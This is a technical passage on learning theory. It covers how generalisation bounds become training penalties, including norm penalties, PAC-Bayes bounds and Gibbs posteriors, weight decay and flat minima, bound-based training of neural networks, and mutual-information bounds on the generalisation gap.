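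### From a limit on the norm to a norm penalty

Data-based penalties still attach to classes, and every model in a class gets the same one. Turning them into a smooth function of the parameters takes a whole family of classes, and linear models provide the standard example. Let H be the linear models w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and suppose that every input has length at most r. If the loss changes by at most ρ when the prediction changes by 1, Rad(H) is at most ρ times the Rademacher complexity of the predictions themselves. That complexity is

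E[max over ‖w‖ ≤ B of w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n] = (B/n) E‖σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ‖.

The vector on the right is the endpoint of a random walk of n steps, each of length at most r. Its average squared length is at most nr², so its average length is at most r√n. The gap bound for the class is therefore 2ρBr/√n plus a term that depends on δ, and the number of parameters does not appear in either term.

So far the bound is constant over the class, because it contains the limit B and not the norm of any particular w. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply structural risk minimisation to classes with B = 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each w with norm above 1 belongs to a class whose limit is at most twice ‖w‖. Replacing B by 2‖w‖ gives the objective

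R̂(w) + (4ρr/√n)‖w‖,

plus a term that hardly varies with w. This is a norm penalty derived from a bound on the gap, but it differs from ridge regression's λ‖w‖² in several ways.

The first difference is in the constants. The 4 contains a factor of 2 from comparing two samples and another from doubling B, and neither depends on the data. With n = 10,000 and ρ = r = 1, the penalty is 0.04‖w‖, so a model with norm 25 already has a penalty of 1.

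The bound also grows with the norm, while the ridge penalty grows with its square. The two are usually connected through the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ B, which is equivalent to ‖w‖² ≤ B². For a convex loss, some value of λ makes the penalised problem R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² give the same solution as the constrained one, but that value depends on the data. To match the penalty of 0.04‖w‖, λ must be 0.02/‖ŵ‖, where ŵ is the solution. This is 0.01 if the solution has norm 2 and 0.002 if it has norm 10. The two penalties can therefore reach the same non-zero solutions, but no fixed λ makes the squared penalty equivalent to the bound on every data set.

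Finally, practitioners usually replace the theoretical value of λ with a tuned one. In an early example, *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (1991), Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 600 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 600 more. They ranked the classifiers by ‖w‖² and derived a squared penalty from the constraint argument. The best λ cut the test error from 12.7% to 6.3%. When they also blurred the images and added products of pairs of pixels, the model had 66,049 weights, but the right penalty reduced the test error to 0.8%, or about 5 images.

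Guyon and colleagues found that the VC bound was lowest at the same λ as the test error. This supports using the bound to choose λ, even though its value was so far from the test error that they rescaled it to fit the plot. But the theorem did not strictly apply. Shrinking w does not change the sign of w·x, so limiting the norm leaves the set of classifiers, and hence the VC dimension, unchanged. They replaced the VC dimension with an effective number of parameters, which has the same form as df in ridge regression and falls as λ rises. The Rademacher argument does not have this problem because its loss depends on the size of w·x as well as its sign.

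Other norms lead to other penalties. By the same reasoning, limiting the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients gives a penalty proportional to that sum, as in the lasso, with a factor of √(ln(2d)/n) for d variables. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, keep both the linear form and the theoretical λ. To compute their penalty, they multiply the size of each hidden unit's outgoing weight by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, then add up the products. They set λ to at least 4√(2 ln(2d)/n), which is about 0.063 for 784 inputs and 60,000 examples. For target functions that such networks can represent efficiently, they prove that the error falls roughly as 1/√n, even with more hidden units than examples. Because their result contains an unspecified constant, it gives the rate at which the error falls but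 not a numerical bound.

### What the penalised choice guarantees

Minimising an upper bound on the risk does not obviously lead to a low risk, because the bound may be loose. A short proof shows how much the looseness can cost. Let pen(h) be a penalty that does not depend on the sample, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ it exceeds the gap of every model at once. Let ĥ minimise R̂(h) + pen(h), and let h° be the model with the lowest value of R(h) + pen(h). Then

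R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + pen(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h°) + pen(h°) ≤ R(h°) + pen(h°) + √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].

The first step uses the bound, and the second holds because ĥ minimises the sum. The third applies Hoeffding's inequality to the single model h°, which does not depend on the sample. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, all three steps hold, so the risk of the selected model is close to the smallest available sum of risk and penalty.

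The guarantee depends only on the penalty of one good model. The penalty can overstate the gaps of bad models without harm, but if it overstates the gap of the best model, the learner may choose a worse one.

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the description-length penalty is 0.236 for a model of 8,000 bits and 0.059 for a model of 500 bits. If the longer model has an expected risk of 0.05 and the shorter one has 0.10, the sums of risk and penalty are 0.286 and 0.159. The learner's risk is then at most 0.165, with probability at least 0.9. But if these are the only two candidates, the learner will almost certainly choose the shorter model, which makes twice as many errors as the longer one.

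Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that any reliable estimate of a trained model's risk can be turned into a penalty. The penalty for class k is the estimated risk minus the training error, plus √(ln k/m), where m measures the precision of the estimate. The square-root term accounts for comparing several classes. The estimate can come from a VC bound, from flipped labels or from m held-out examples.

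Using held-out examples replaces the class-wide bound in the guarantee with the average gap of the trained model. It also adds √(ln k/m) + 1/√(2m) to the guarantee and leaves m fewer examples for training. For the third class in the table above, with 1,000 examples held out, the two added terms total about 0.056, while the VC bound was 0.252. Held-out data therefore give the stronger guarantee unless the average gap is above roughly 0.2.

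## How does a PAC-Bayes bound become a training objective?

The description-length bound gives each model h a penalty of ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the model's prior probability. For neural networks with continuous weights, this penalty is infinite, because a continuous prior gives any single setting of the weights probability zero. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by bounding the average gap over a distribution of models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual term for guarantees that hold with high probability.) A distribution spread over a small region of weights can have a finite penalty, and the penalty varies smoothly as the region moves or changes shape, so gradient descent can minimise it.

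### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The learner fixes a prior P over models before seeing the data and chooses a posterior Q afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the requirements are weaker. As Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, explain, the prior is only a reference distribution, and the posterior can be any distribution, whether or not it follows from Bayes' rule. The bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws a new model from Q for every prediction. Its expected and empirical risks are averages over those draws:

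R(Q) = E[R(w)] and R̂(Q) = E[R̂(w)], with w drawn from Q.

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(w)/P(w))], with w drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is the same as the description-length penalty. For the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers with equal prior weights, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 if Q is concentrated on the best one, and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 if Q is divided equally among the best 100.

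### A proof of Catoni's bound

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and fix a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λKL(Q‖P) + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) states the bound in this form and traces it to Olivier Catoni's 2004 work. The proof controls the gap under the prior, which doesn't depend on the data, and then transfers the result to the posterior.

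**Hoeffding's lemma.** For a fixed model w, the gap R(w) − R̂(w) is an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero and a range of at most 1. Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of the exponential of such a term, and multiplying the n limits together gives

E[exp((R(w) − R̂(w))/λ)] ≤ exp(1/(8nλ²)),

where the average is over training samples. The inequality holds for every w, so it also holds on average when w comes from the prior. Write M for the prior average of exp((R(w) − R̂(w))/λ) on one particular sample. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places, and the average of M over samples is at most exp(1/(8nλ²)).

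**Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

ln M ≤ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ²).

By change of measure, the average of any function g under any posterior Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln E[exp(g(w))], with w drawn from the prior P. The prior average E[exp(g(w))] equals the average under Q of exp(g(w) − ln(Q(w)/P(w))). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so ln E[exp(g(w))] is at least the average of g under Q minus KL(Q‖P).

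Taking g to be the gap divided by λ gives

(R(Q) − R̂(Q))/λ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ²),

and multiplying by λ completes the proof. Randomness enters only through M, which does not involve Q. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, and the learner can use the data to choose among them.

A larger λ increases the first two penalty terms and reduces the last. For a given divergence the best choice is λ = 1/√(8n[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]), and the whole penalty is then √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)). This is the description-length penalty with the KL divergence in place of ln(1/P(h)). However, the best λ depends on the posterior and so on the data, while the proof needs a λ fixed in advance. The learner can try several values and split δ between them, or use a bound without λ. The classic PAC-Bayes bound, due to David McAllester and later sharpened by Andreas Maurer, is

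R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

For 50,000 examples, the additional ln(2√n) is only about 6, while the divergence for a neural network is often in the thousands.

### The Gibbs posterior

Only the first two terms of Catoni's bound depend on Q, so minimising the bound means minimising

R̂(Q) + λKL(Q‖P).

This is a training loss plus a penalty, and the solution has an explicit formula. Define the Gibbs posterior as

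G(w) = P(w) exp(−R̂(w)/λ)/Z,

where Z is the prior average of exp(−R̂(w)/λ), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this definition into KL(Q‖G) and rearranging gives

R̂(Q) + λKL(Q‖P) = λKL(Q‖G) − λ ln Z.

The last term does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is zero only when Q = G. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, and the lowest value of the objective is −λ ln Z.

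Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors. On n = 500 examples, one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. Each has prior weight ½, λ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weaker predictor's weight by exp(−50), so almost all the probability goes to the perfect one and the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The guarantee is

0 + 0.01 × 0.69 + 0.01 × ln 20 + 1/(8 × 500 × 0.01) ≈ 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062.

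The choice between the two predictors accounts for only 0.007 of this. Even the best λ would lower the guarantee only to 0.061. With a million predictors of equal prior weight, one perfect and the rest wrong half the time, the guarantee would be 0.193.

The prior in the two-predictor example has an average empirical risk of ¼. A prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1 has a lower average, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that its guarantee is worse, at 0.155. The learner needs some prior weight on a very good predictor, and bad predictors in the prior do little harm because the posterior can give them no weight.

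The value of λ determines how large a difference in training loss must be to change the posterior much. If the second predictor had an empirical risk of 0.005, the Gibbs posterior would still assign it 38% probability. Discarding it would lower the average training loss by 0.002 but raise the KL term by nearly 0.007.

The Bayesian posterior is a special case. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = 1/n, the factor exp(−R̂(w)/λ) is the likelihood of the whole training set. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses this to show that minimising the bound is equivalent to maximising the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. The guarantee needs a bounded loss, but the negative log-likelihood is generally unbounded. Even with a loss between 0 and 1, setting λ = 1/n keeps the term 1/(8nλ) at ⅛ for every n. Germain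 and colleagues point out that with λ = 1/√n, every term in the penalty shrinks as n grows.

### Weight decay and flat minima

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the Gibbs posterior exactly, so practitioners restrict Q to simpler distributions, usually Gaussians. Let the prior be a Gaussian with centre w₀ and width s in every direction, and let the posterior have the same width and a new centre w. At a point v, the logarithm of Q(v)/P(v) is

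(‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2s²).

When v comes from Q, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + ds² for d weights, and the second averages ds². Subtracting gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²).

The objective becomes

E[R̂(w + ε)] + (λ/(2s²))‖w − w₀‖²,

where ε is Gaussian noise of width s. When w₀ = 0, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Deep-learning practitioners call this penalty weight decay, because each gradient step on it shrinks every weight by the same fraction. The KL term thus gives the squared norm directly, whereas the argument from nested classes gave a penalty proportional to the norm itself.

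Ordinary weight decay omits the noise, which the bound requires. A smaller noise scale s damages the predictions less but increases the divergence. If the trained weights are at distance 10 from the prior's centre, the divergence is 5,000 for s = 0.1 and 20,000 for s = 0.05. As s approaches zero, the randomised predictor approaches the ordinary one and the bound grows without limit.

The noise also favours flat minima, which are regions of weight space where the training loss changes little when the weights move. For small noise,

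E[R̂(w + ε)] ≈ R̂(w) + (s²/2)T,

where T is the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to each weight. Suppose two minima have the same training loss of 0.02 and lie equally far from w₀, but T is 2 at one and 20 at the other. With s = 0.1, the average loss rises to 0.03 at the flat minimum and 0.12 at the sharp one, so the objective favours the flat one.

Curvature alone depends on the units used to measure the weights. If s could be chosen freely, the sum of the curvature and distance terms would have a minimum of √(λT)‖w − w₀‖. Measuring the weights in units half as large doubles the distance and divides T by four, so this product is unchanged.

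A posterior can also have a different width for each weight. If the prior has width τ everywhere and the posterior has width sᵢ for weight i, the divergence is

½ Σ [sᵢ²/τ² − 1 + (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/τ² + ln(τ²/sᵢ²)].

A weight that barely affects the predictions can keep the prior's centre and width, in which case it adds nothing to the divergence. Narrowing a weight to a tenth of the prior's width adds about 1.8, even if its centre stays where it was. The divergence therefore depends on how many weights need precise values, so a network with more weights doesn't always have a larger divergence. Researchers in the 1990s similarly argued that a flat minimum has a shorter description because each weight needs fewer digits.

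Pierre Foret and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes argument of this kind to motivate sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method they introduced in 2020. They started from a Gaussian posterior and assumed that adding noise to the trained weights does not reduce the expected risk on average. Since Gaussian noise in many dimensions nearly always has about the same length, they replaced the average loss under noise with the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights. The resulting upper bound on the expected risk is the worst training loss within that distance plus a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

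The algorithm departs from this bound in several ways. It takes a single step of length ρ uphill, rather than finding the worst nearby point, and uses the gradient there to update the original weights. It does this on small batches of data, and its users replace the derived penalty with ordinary weight decay and tune ρ. At the settings people use, the bound would be vacuous. For d weights, noise of length ρ has a width of ρ/√d, and with the best possible prior width the divergence is (d/2) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²). With a million weights, a norm of 10 and ρ = 0.05, this is about 5.3 million. With 50,000 examples, the classic penalty would be above 7. The bound suggested the form of the objective, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

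Moving from noisy weights to a single network also has a cost, unless the loss is convex in the weights. For a convex loss, the expected risk at the posterior's mean is never above the average risk R(Q). Neural networks do not have this property. In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) write the cost for a posterior with mean w̄ as

[R(w̄) − R(Q)] − [R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q)].

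The difference between the loss at the mean weights and the average loss under noise has its own generalisation gap. For smooth losses and networks, this gap can be bounded by terms that shrink as 1/√n and depend on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. A regulariser built from these terms has been tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

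### Training a network on its bound

When the empirical risk is small, the square root in the classic bound makes it much looser than necessary. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is tighter. Write

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

for the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q, is

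kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The guarantee is the largest R(Q) that satisfies this inequality. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly. If R̂(Q) = 0.028 and K = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.058, while the classic bound gives 0.099.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to get useful guarantees this way for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They used 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They first trained an ordinary network, then used its weights as the starting centre of a Gaussian posterior with a separate width for each weight. They centred the prior on the network's random initialisation, which does not depend on the data. They chose the prior's width from a fixed grid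 and split δ across the grid.

Gradient descent then adjusted the posterior's centre and widths. Averaging the loss over the posterior takes too much computation, so each step drew one set of noisy weights and used the gradient of the loss there, which is correct on average. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the error rate, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a prediction changes, so Dziugaite and Roy trained on the logistic loss, a smooth surrogate that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. They added the square-root penalty, whose gradient is easy to calculate.

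After training, they computed a certificate for the error rate. They estimated the posterior's training error from 150,000 networks drawn from it, added a margin for sampling error, and applied the kl bound. The results for two networks, and for one trained on random labels, were as follows:

| Network | Parameters | KL divergence | Test error under noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
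| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.503 | vacuous |

The guarantees were about five times the test error or more, but well below the 0.5 error of random guessing. The second network has five times as many parameters as the first, but its divergence is only two-thirds larger. On random labels, the posterior moved so far from the prior that the penalty alone was 1.35. For the first network, the square-root form of the bound would have given about 0.245 with the same training error and divergence, which is considerably higher than the kl bound.

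Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues brought the training objective closer to the kl bound. One of their two new objectives was

(√(R̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))²,

which is tighter than the classic bound when the expected risk is below ¼. With the values above, R̂(Q) = 0.028 and K = 0.01, it equals 0.064. They trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the theorem needs one. They therefore set a minimum value for every predicted probability and divided the loss by its new maximum, so that it lay between 0 and 1. Their version of the older objective also gave better certificates than Dziugaite and Roy had obtained, so part of the improvement came from the training procedure.

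### Learning the prior from part of the data

The largest improvement comes from a better prior. The prior must not depend on the examples in the bound, but it can depend on other examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on one part of the data and used its weights as the prior's centre. They then trained the posterior from those weights and calculated the certificate using only the examples not used for the prior. This reduces the n in the bound, but it can reduce the divergence much more, because the posterior needs to move less from trained weights than from a random initialisation. On the full ten-digit MNIST task, the certificates fell to about 1.5%.

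Once the prior is a trained network, however, testing that network on the remaining examples is a simpler way to get a guarantee. Suppose 30,000 examples remain, δ is 0.025, and both the prior's network and the posterior have an error rate of 1% on them. If the posterior's divergence from the prior is 50, the kl bound guarantees an error below 1.8%. An ordinary test bound on the prior's network guarantees an error below 1.2%, because it has no divergence term. The second stage of training improves the guarantee only if it lowers the error enough to make up this difference.

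In practice, a PAC-Bayes bound rarely becomes a training objective. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reanalysed fourteen published results with learned priors, and in thirteen of them a test bound gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. Learning the prior also weakens the argument that PAC-Bayes bounds explain why networks generalise, because the prior's network must already generalise well.

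### Certificates and objectives since 2025

Without a learned prior, the guarantees are still much weaker. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, trained networks on MNIST using only randomly initialised priors, and their best guarantee for the error rate was 0.315. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 0.9, their best guarantees for three small networks were between 0.74 and 0.76. For larger networks, the bound was vacuous, and minimising it left the posterior at the prior, with zero divergence, because the penalty for any useful change exceeded the benefit.

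Their experiments also show that a surrogate loss can give the penalty too much weight. The bounded cross-entropy was about 0.05 when the error rate was about 0.17, and the two rose and fell nearly in proportion. Reducing the surrogate by 0.01 therefore reduced the error by about 0.035, so an objective based on the surrogate underweighted errors relative to the KL term. García-Pérez and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the surrogate's gradient by the estimated ratio of the two losses. The correction improved the error-rate guarantee from 0.425 to 0.345 for the quadratic objective of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. When García-Pérez and colleagues tuned the weight on the KL term instead, three different objectives all reached 0.315. Most of the difference between the objectives therefore came from the balance between loss and penalty, and little from the tightness of the underlying bounds.

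Training fewer parameters can also reduce the divergence. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes objectives to model merging, which combines the weights of several existing networks. In one version, training adjusts only how much each network contributes to each layer. Training directly on the bound often turned vacuous guarantees into useful ones, and a prior learned on part of the data helped further.

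*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) credits PAC-Bayes and compression with most of the strongest guarantees computed so far for deep networks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines the two for language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. The posterior puts all its probability on a single compressed model, so no randomisation is needed. Of the bounds the paper compares, a generalised version of Catoni's gave the tightest guarantees.

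Another method, which *Escaping Parameter Space* attributes to Bazinet and colleagues (2026), certifies one predictor and transfers the guarantee to another. If the target predictor is wrong on an input, either the certified predictor is also wrong or the two disagree. The target's error rate is therefore at most the certified predictor's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, so this method can provide a guarantee for a deterministic network when labelled data are scarce.

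### Changing the weight on the KL term

Practitioners often multiply the KL term by a number chosen for good performance. An early example is Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues proposed in 2015 for training networks with random weights. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe it, the objective is R̂(Q) + ηKL(Q‖P)/n, with η tuned on validation data. In Catoni's bound, this corresponds to λ = η/n, so the term 1/(8nλ) equals 1/(8η). The bound is valid for any η fixed in advance, but at η = 0.1 this term alone is 1.25, which makes the bound vacuous.

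A learner can re-weight the penalty during training and still keep the guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior, however the learner found it, so the learner can train with any weight and then calculate a certificate with the correct one. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained their figure of 0.315 this way. The guarantee no longer holds when people treat the re-weighted objective as the bound, or when they use a different predictor from the one the bound covers.

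*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee in both ways. It trains robots to imitate demonstrations using diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. The training objective has the form of a PAC-Bayes bound, but in one experiment the divergence was multiplied by 10⁻⁴. The squared-error loss also has no upper limit, although the paper notes that it falls below 1 early in training. At test time, the policy uses the posterior's mean instead of random draws. The paper reports higher success rates than standard diffusion policies, with the largest gains on complex tasks or with few demonstrations. This is evidence that the penalty is a useful regulariser, but the bound does not guarantee the policy's performance.

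Too small a weight can also cause overfitting when the labels are noisy. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the objective

H(R̂(Q)) + λKL(Q‖P),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and both terms are in bits. The entropy increases with the training error up to ½, so this is still a trade-off between fit and divergence. They suppose that some posterior close to the prior has expected risk L*, and calculate the worst error the learner can end up with as n grows. The answer depends on nλ, and nλ = 1 corresponds to a Bayesian method that estimates the noise level from the data. For L* = 0.1, meaning that the good posterior is wrong on 10% of new examples, their formula gives:

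| nλ | Worst-case error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |

The figure of 28% comes from the same selection effect as in the coin-flip contest. With a 10% error rate, the entropy term for the good posterior is about 0.47. Suppose the prior also contains about 2^(0.47n) bad models, each wrong on 28% of new examples, independently of the others. Each fits all n training examples with probability 0.72ⁿ, or about 2^(−0.47n), so probably at least one of them does. Singling out that model requires about 0.47n bits of divergence, which adds about 0.47 to the objective when λ = 1/n. The lucky model therefore scores as well as the good posterior. More data does not help, because the reduction in entropy and the added divergence grow at the same rate.

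Zhu and colleagues show that the worst-case error falls to L* if nλ increases with n, but more slowly than n/ln n. The best growth rate for nλ is about √n, so λ should shrink roughly as 1/√n, as in Catoni's bound when the divergence stays fixed. If nλ shrinks to zero, the worst-case error approaches 100%. If nλ grows faster than n, the posterior stays close to the prior and the learner underfits, with a worst-case error near 50%.

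These are worst cases, with the prior and the data chosen to make the method fail, so a tuned network may do much better with a small weight. The worst-case error also depends on the noise. When L* is zero, the formula gives a limiting error of zero for any fixed positive nλ. At nλ = 1, the worst-case error is about 5% when L* is 1% and 28% when L* is 10%.

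## Can limiting what the model reveals about its data serve as a regulariser?

A PAC-Bayes penalty can be large even when the trained model hardly depends on the data. In the example with one perfect predictor and one poor one, the divergence was ln 2, although almost any training set leads to the same predictor. The average divergence is smallest when the prior is the distribution of the trained model over all possible training sets, and it then equals the mutual information between the trained model and the training set.

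### A bound on the average gap

Let S be the training set and W the trained model. Training on S produces a distribution Q_S over models, which is concentrated on a single model if the algorithm is deterministic. Let Q̄ be the average of Q_S over the training sets that D could produce. The mutual information is

I(W;S) = E[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)],

where the average is over training sets. It is zero if W does not depend on S, and it grows as different training sets lead to more clearly different models. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets it as the average inefficiency of describing W without using S. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

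Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that mutual information limits the bias that arises when an analyst looks at the data before picking one of several results to report. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the bound to algorithms that choose from infinitely many models. For a loss between 0 and 1,

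E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √(I(W;S)/(2n)).

The proof applies the change-of-measure inequality from PAC-Bayes theory to pairs of a model and a training set. Compare the actual pair (W, S) with a decoupled pair, in which the model comes from a different, independent training set. The KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is I(W;S). In the decoupled pair, W does not depend on S, so Hoeffding's lemma applies as it does to a model fixed in advance. Taking g to be the gap divided by λ gives

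E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ λI(W;S) + 1/(8nλ)

for every λ > 0. The best λ gives the bound above. Here it depends on the algorithm and on D but not on the sample, so optimising it costs nothing.

The result bounds only the average gap. To bound the gap with probability at least 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky need a number of examples that grows with I(W;S)/δ, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ).

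If the learner picks one of k models, the mutual information is at most ln k. For the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers this is 6.9 nats, so with n = 100 the average gap is at most 0.186. The actual average gap for the selected classifier is about 0.16. The class-wide bound of 0.223 is higher because it has to hold on 95% of samples.

Choosing less greedily reveals less about the data. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who picks at random among the m₀ best of m results, which lowers the information to ln(m/m₀). Picking at random among the best 100 coin-flippers reveals 2.3 nats. The bound on the average gap is then 0.107, and the actual average gap is about 0.09.

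Unlike the size of a class, mutual information also depends on the data distribution. Suppose one of the 1,000 classifiers is wrong on only 10% of new examples. The learner picks that classifier on nearly every sample, so the choice reveals almost nothing about the sample, and the mutual information bound is close to zero while the class-wide bound is still 0.223.

The same calculation applies to tuning. If someone tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest error on 1,000 validation examples, the choice reveals at most ln 20 ≈ 3 nats about those examples. The chosen model's validation error is therefore too low by at most 0.039 on average. Xu and Raginsky show that the information from successive choices adds up, even when later choices depend on earlier ones. After ten such rounds on the same validation set, the choices reveal at most 30 nats in total, and the bound on the average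 error gap rises to 0.122.

### Replacing mutual information with a computable penalty

A learner can't simply add I(W;S) to the training loss, because computing it requires Q̄, an average over all the training sets that the unknown D could produce. Like the average gap, mutual information is also a property of the whole algorithm, so it cannot serve as a penalty P(w). Suppose one algorithm outputs w on every sample, and another outputs w only on the present one. Both produce the same model on this sample, but the first algorithm's output reveals nothing about its data, while the second's may reveal a great deal.

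Xu and Raginsky replace I(W;S) with the average divergence from a fixed prior P. Writing ln(Q_S/P) as ln(Q_S/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P) and averaging gives

E[KL(Q_S‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(Q̄‖P).

The last term is never negative, so the average divergence from any fixed prior is at least I(W;S), with equality when P = Q̄. In the example with two predictors, the last term accounts for almost all of the ln 2. The learner can now minimise R̂(Q) + λKL(Q‖P) on its training set without knowing D, and the solution is the Gibbs posterior.

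This substitution also leads to a guarantee on the expected risk. The Gibbs posterior scores at least as well on this objective as an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs some fixed model w. Adding the bound on the gap shows that, for every w,

E[R(W)] ≤ R(w) + λ ln(1/P(w)) + 1/(8nλ).

Xu and Raginsky prove a version with a larger constant in the last term. With 1,000 equally weighted models, n = 100 and the best λ, the expected risk is at most 0.186 above that of the best model. Choosing the model with the lowest training error gives the same guarantee, so the penalty doesn't improve it in this case. If the prior gives the best model half the weight, the bound falls to 0.059, because the penalty lets the learner use that prior knowledge.

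Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, point out that training language models on human feedback uses an objective of the same form. The pre-trained model serves as the prior, and the loss is the negative of a learned reward model's score for a response. The KL term discourages the language model from exploiting errors in that score. However, the distributions here are over responses, not weights, so the bound on the gap does not apply directly.

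### An exact gap for the Gibbs posterior

For the Gibbs posterior, information determines the average gap exactly. The formula also uses the KL divergence in the reverse direction,

L(W;S) = E[KL(Q̄‖Q_S)],

which information theorists call lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, prove that

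E[R(W) − R̂(W)] = λ[I(W;S) + L(W;S)].

This follows from the logarithm of the Gibbs posterior, ln P(w) − R̂(w)/λ − ln Z. By the definitions of I and L, its average over actual pairs minus its average over decoupled pairs is I(W;S) + L(W;S). The term ln P(w) depends only on the model and ln Z only on the data, so each has the same average over both kinds of pairs and cancels. What remains is the average of R̂(W) over decoupled pairs minus its average over actual pairs, all divided by λ. In a decoupled pair the training set is fresh data for the model, so the first average is the expected risk and the difference between the two averages is the gap.

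The formula needs only a non-negative loss, and it holds even if the training examples are not independent, provided that R(w) means the average loss on a fresh training set. It implies that the average gap is never negative and that I(W;S) is at most the average gap divided by λ. If the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, substituting this limit on I(W;S) into the mutual-information bound shows that the average gap is at most 1/(2nλ).

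Aminian and colleagues work out the formula for estimating the mean of a random vector. Suppose the vector has d coordinates with variance 1, the loss is the squared distance, and the prior is a Gaussian of width 1. The average gap is then

2d/(n(1 + λ/2)).

With d = 20, n = 100 and λ = 0.4, this is 0.333, the same as in the ridge regression example at λ = 0.2. The two agree because, with a prior of width 1, the KL term acts as a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². If the data are Gaussian, I is 0.408 nats and L is 0.425 nats, and 0.4 times their sum is again 0.333. Drawing W from the posterior instead of using the posterior mean adds 3.3 to both the training loss and the expected risk, so the gap is unchanged.

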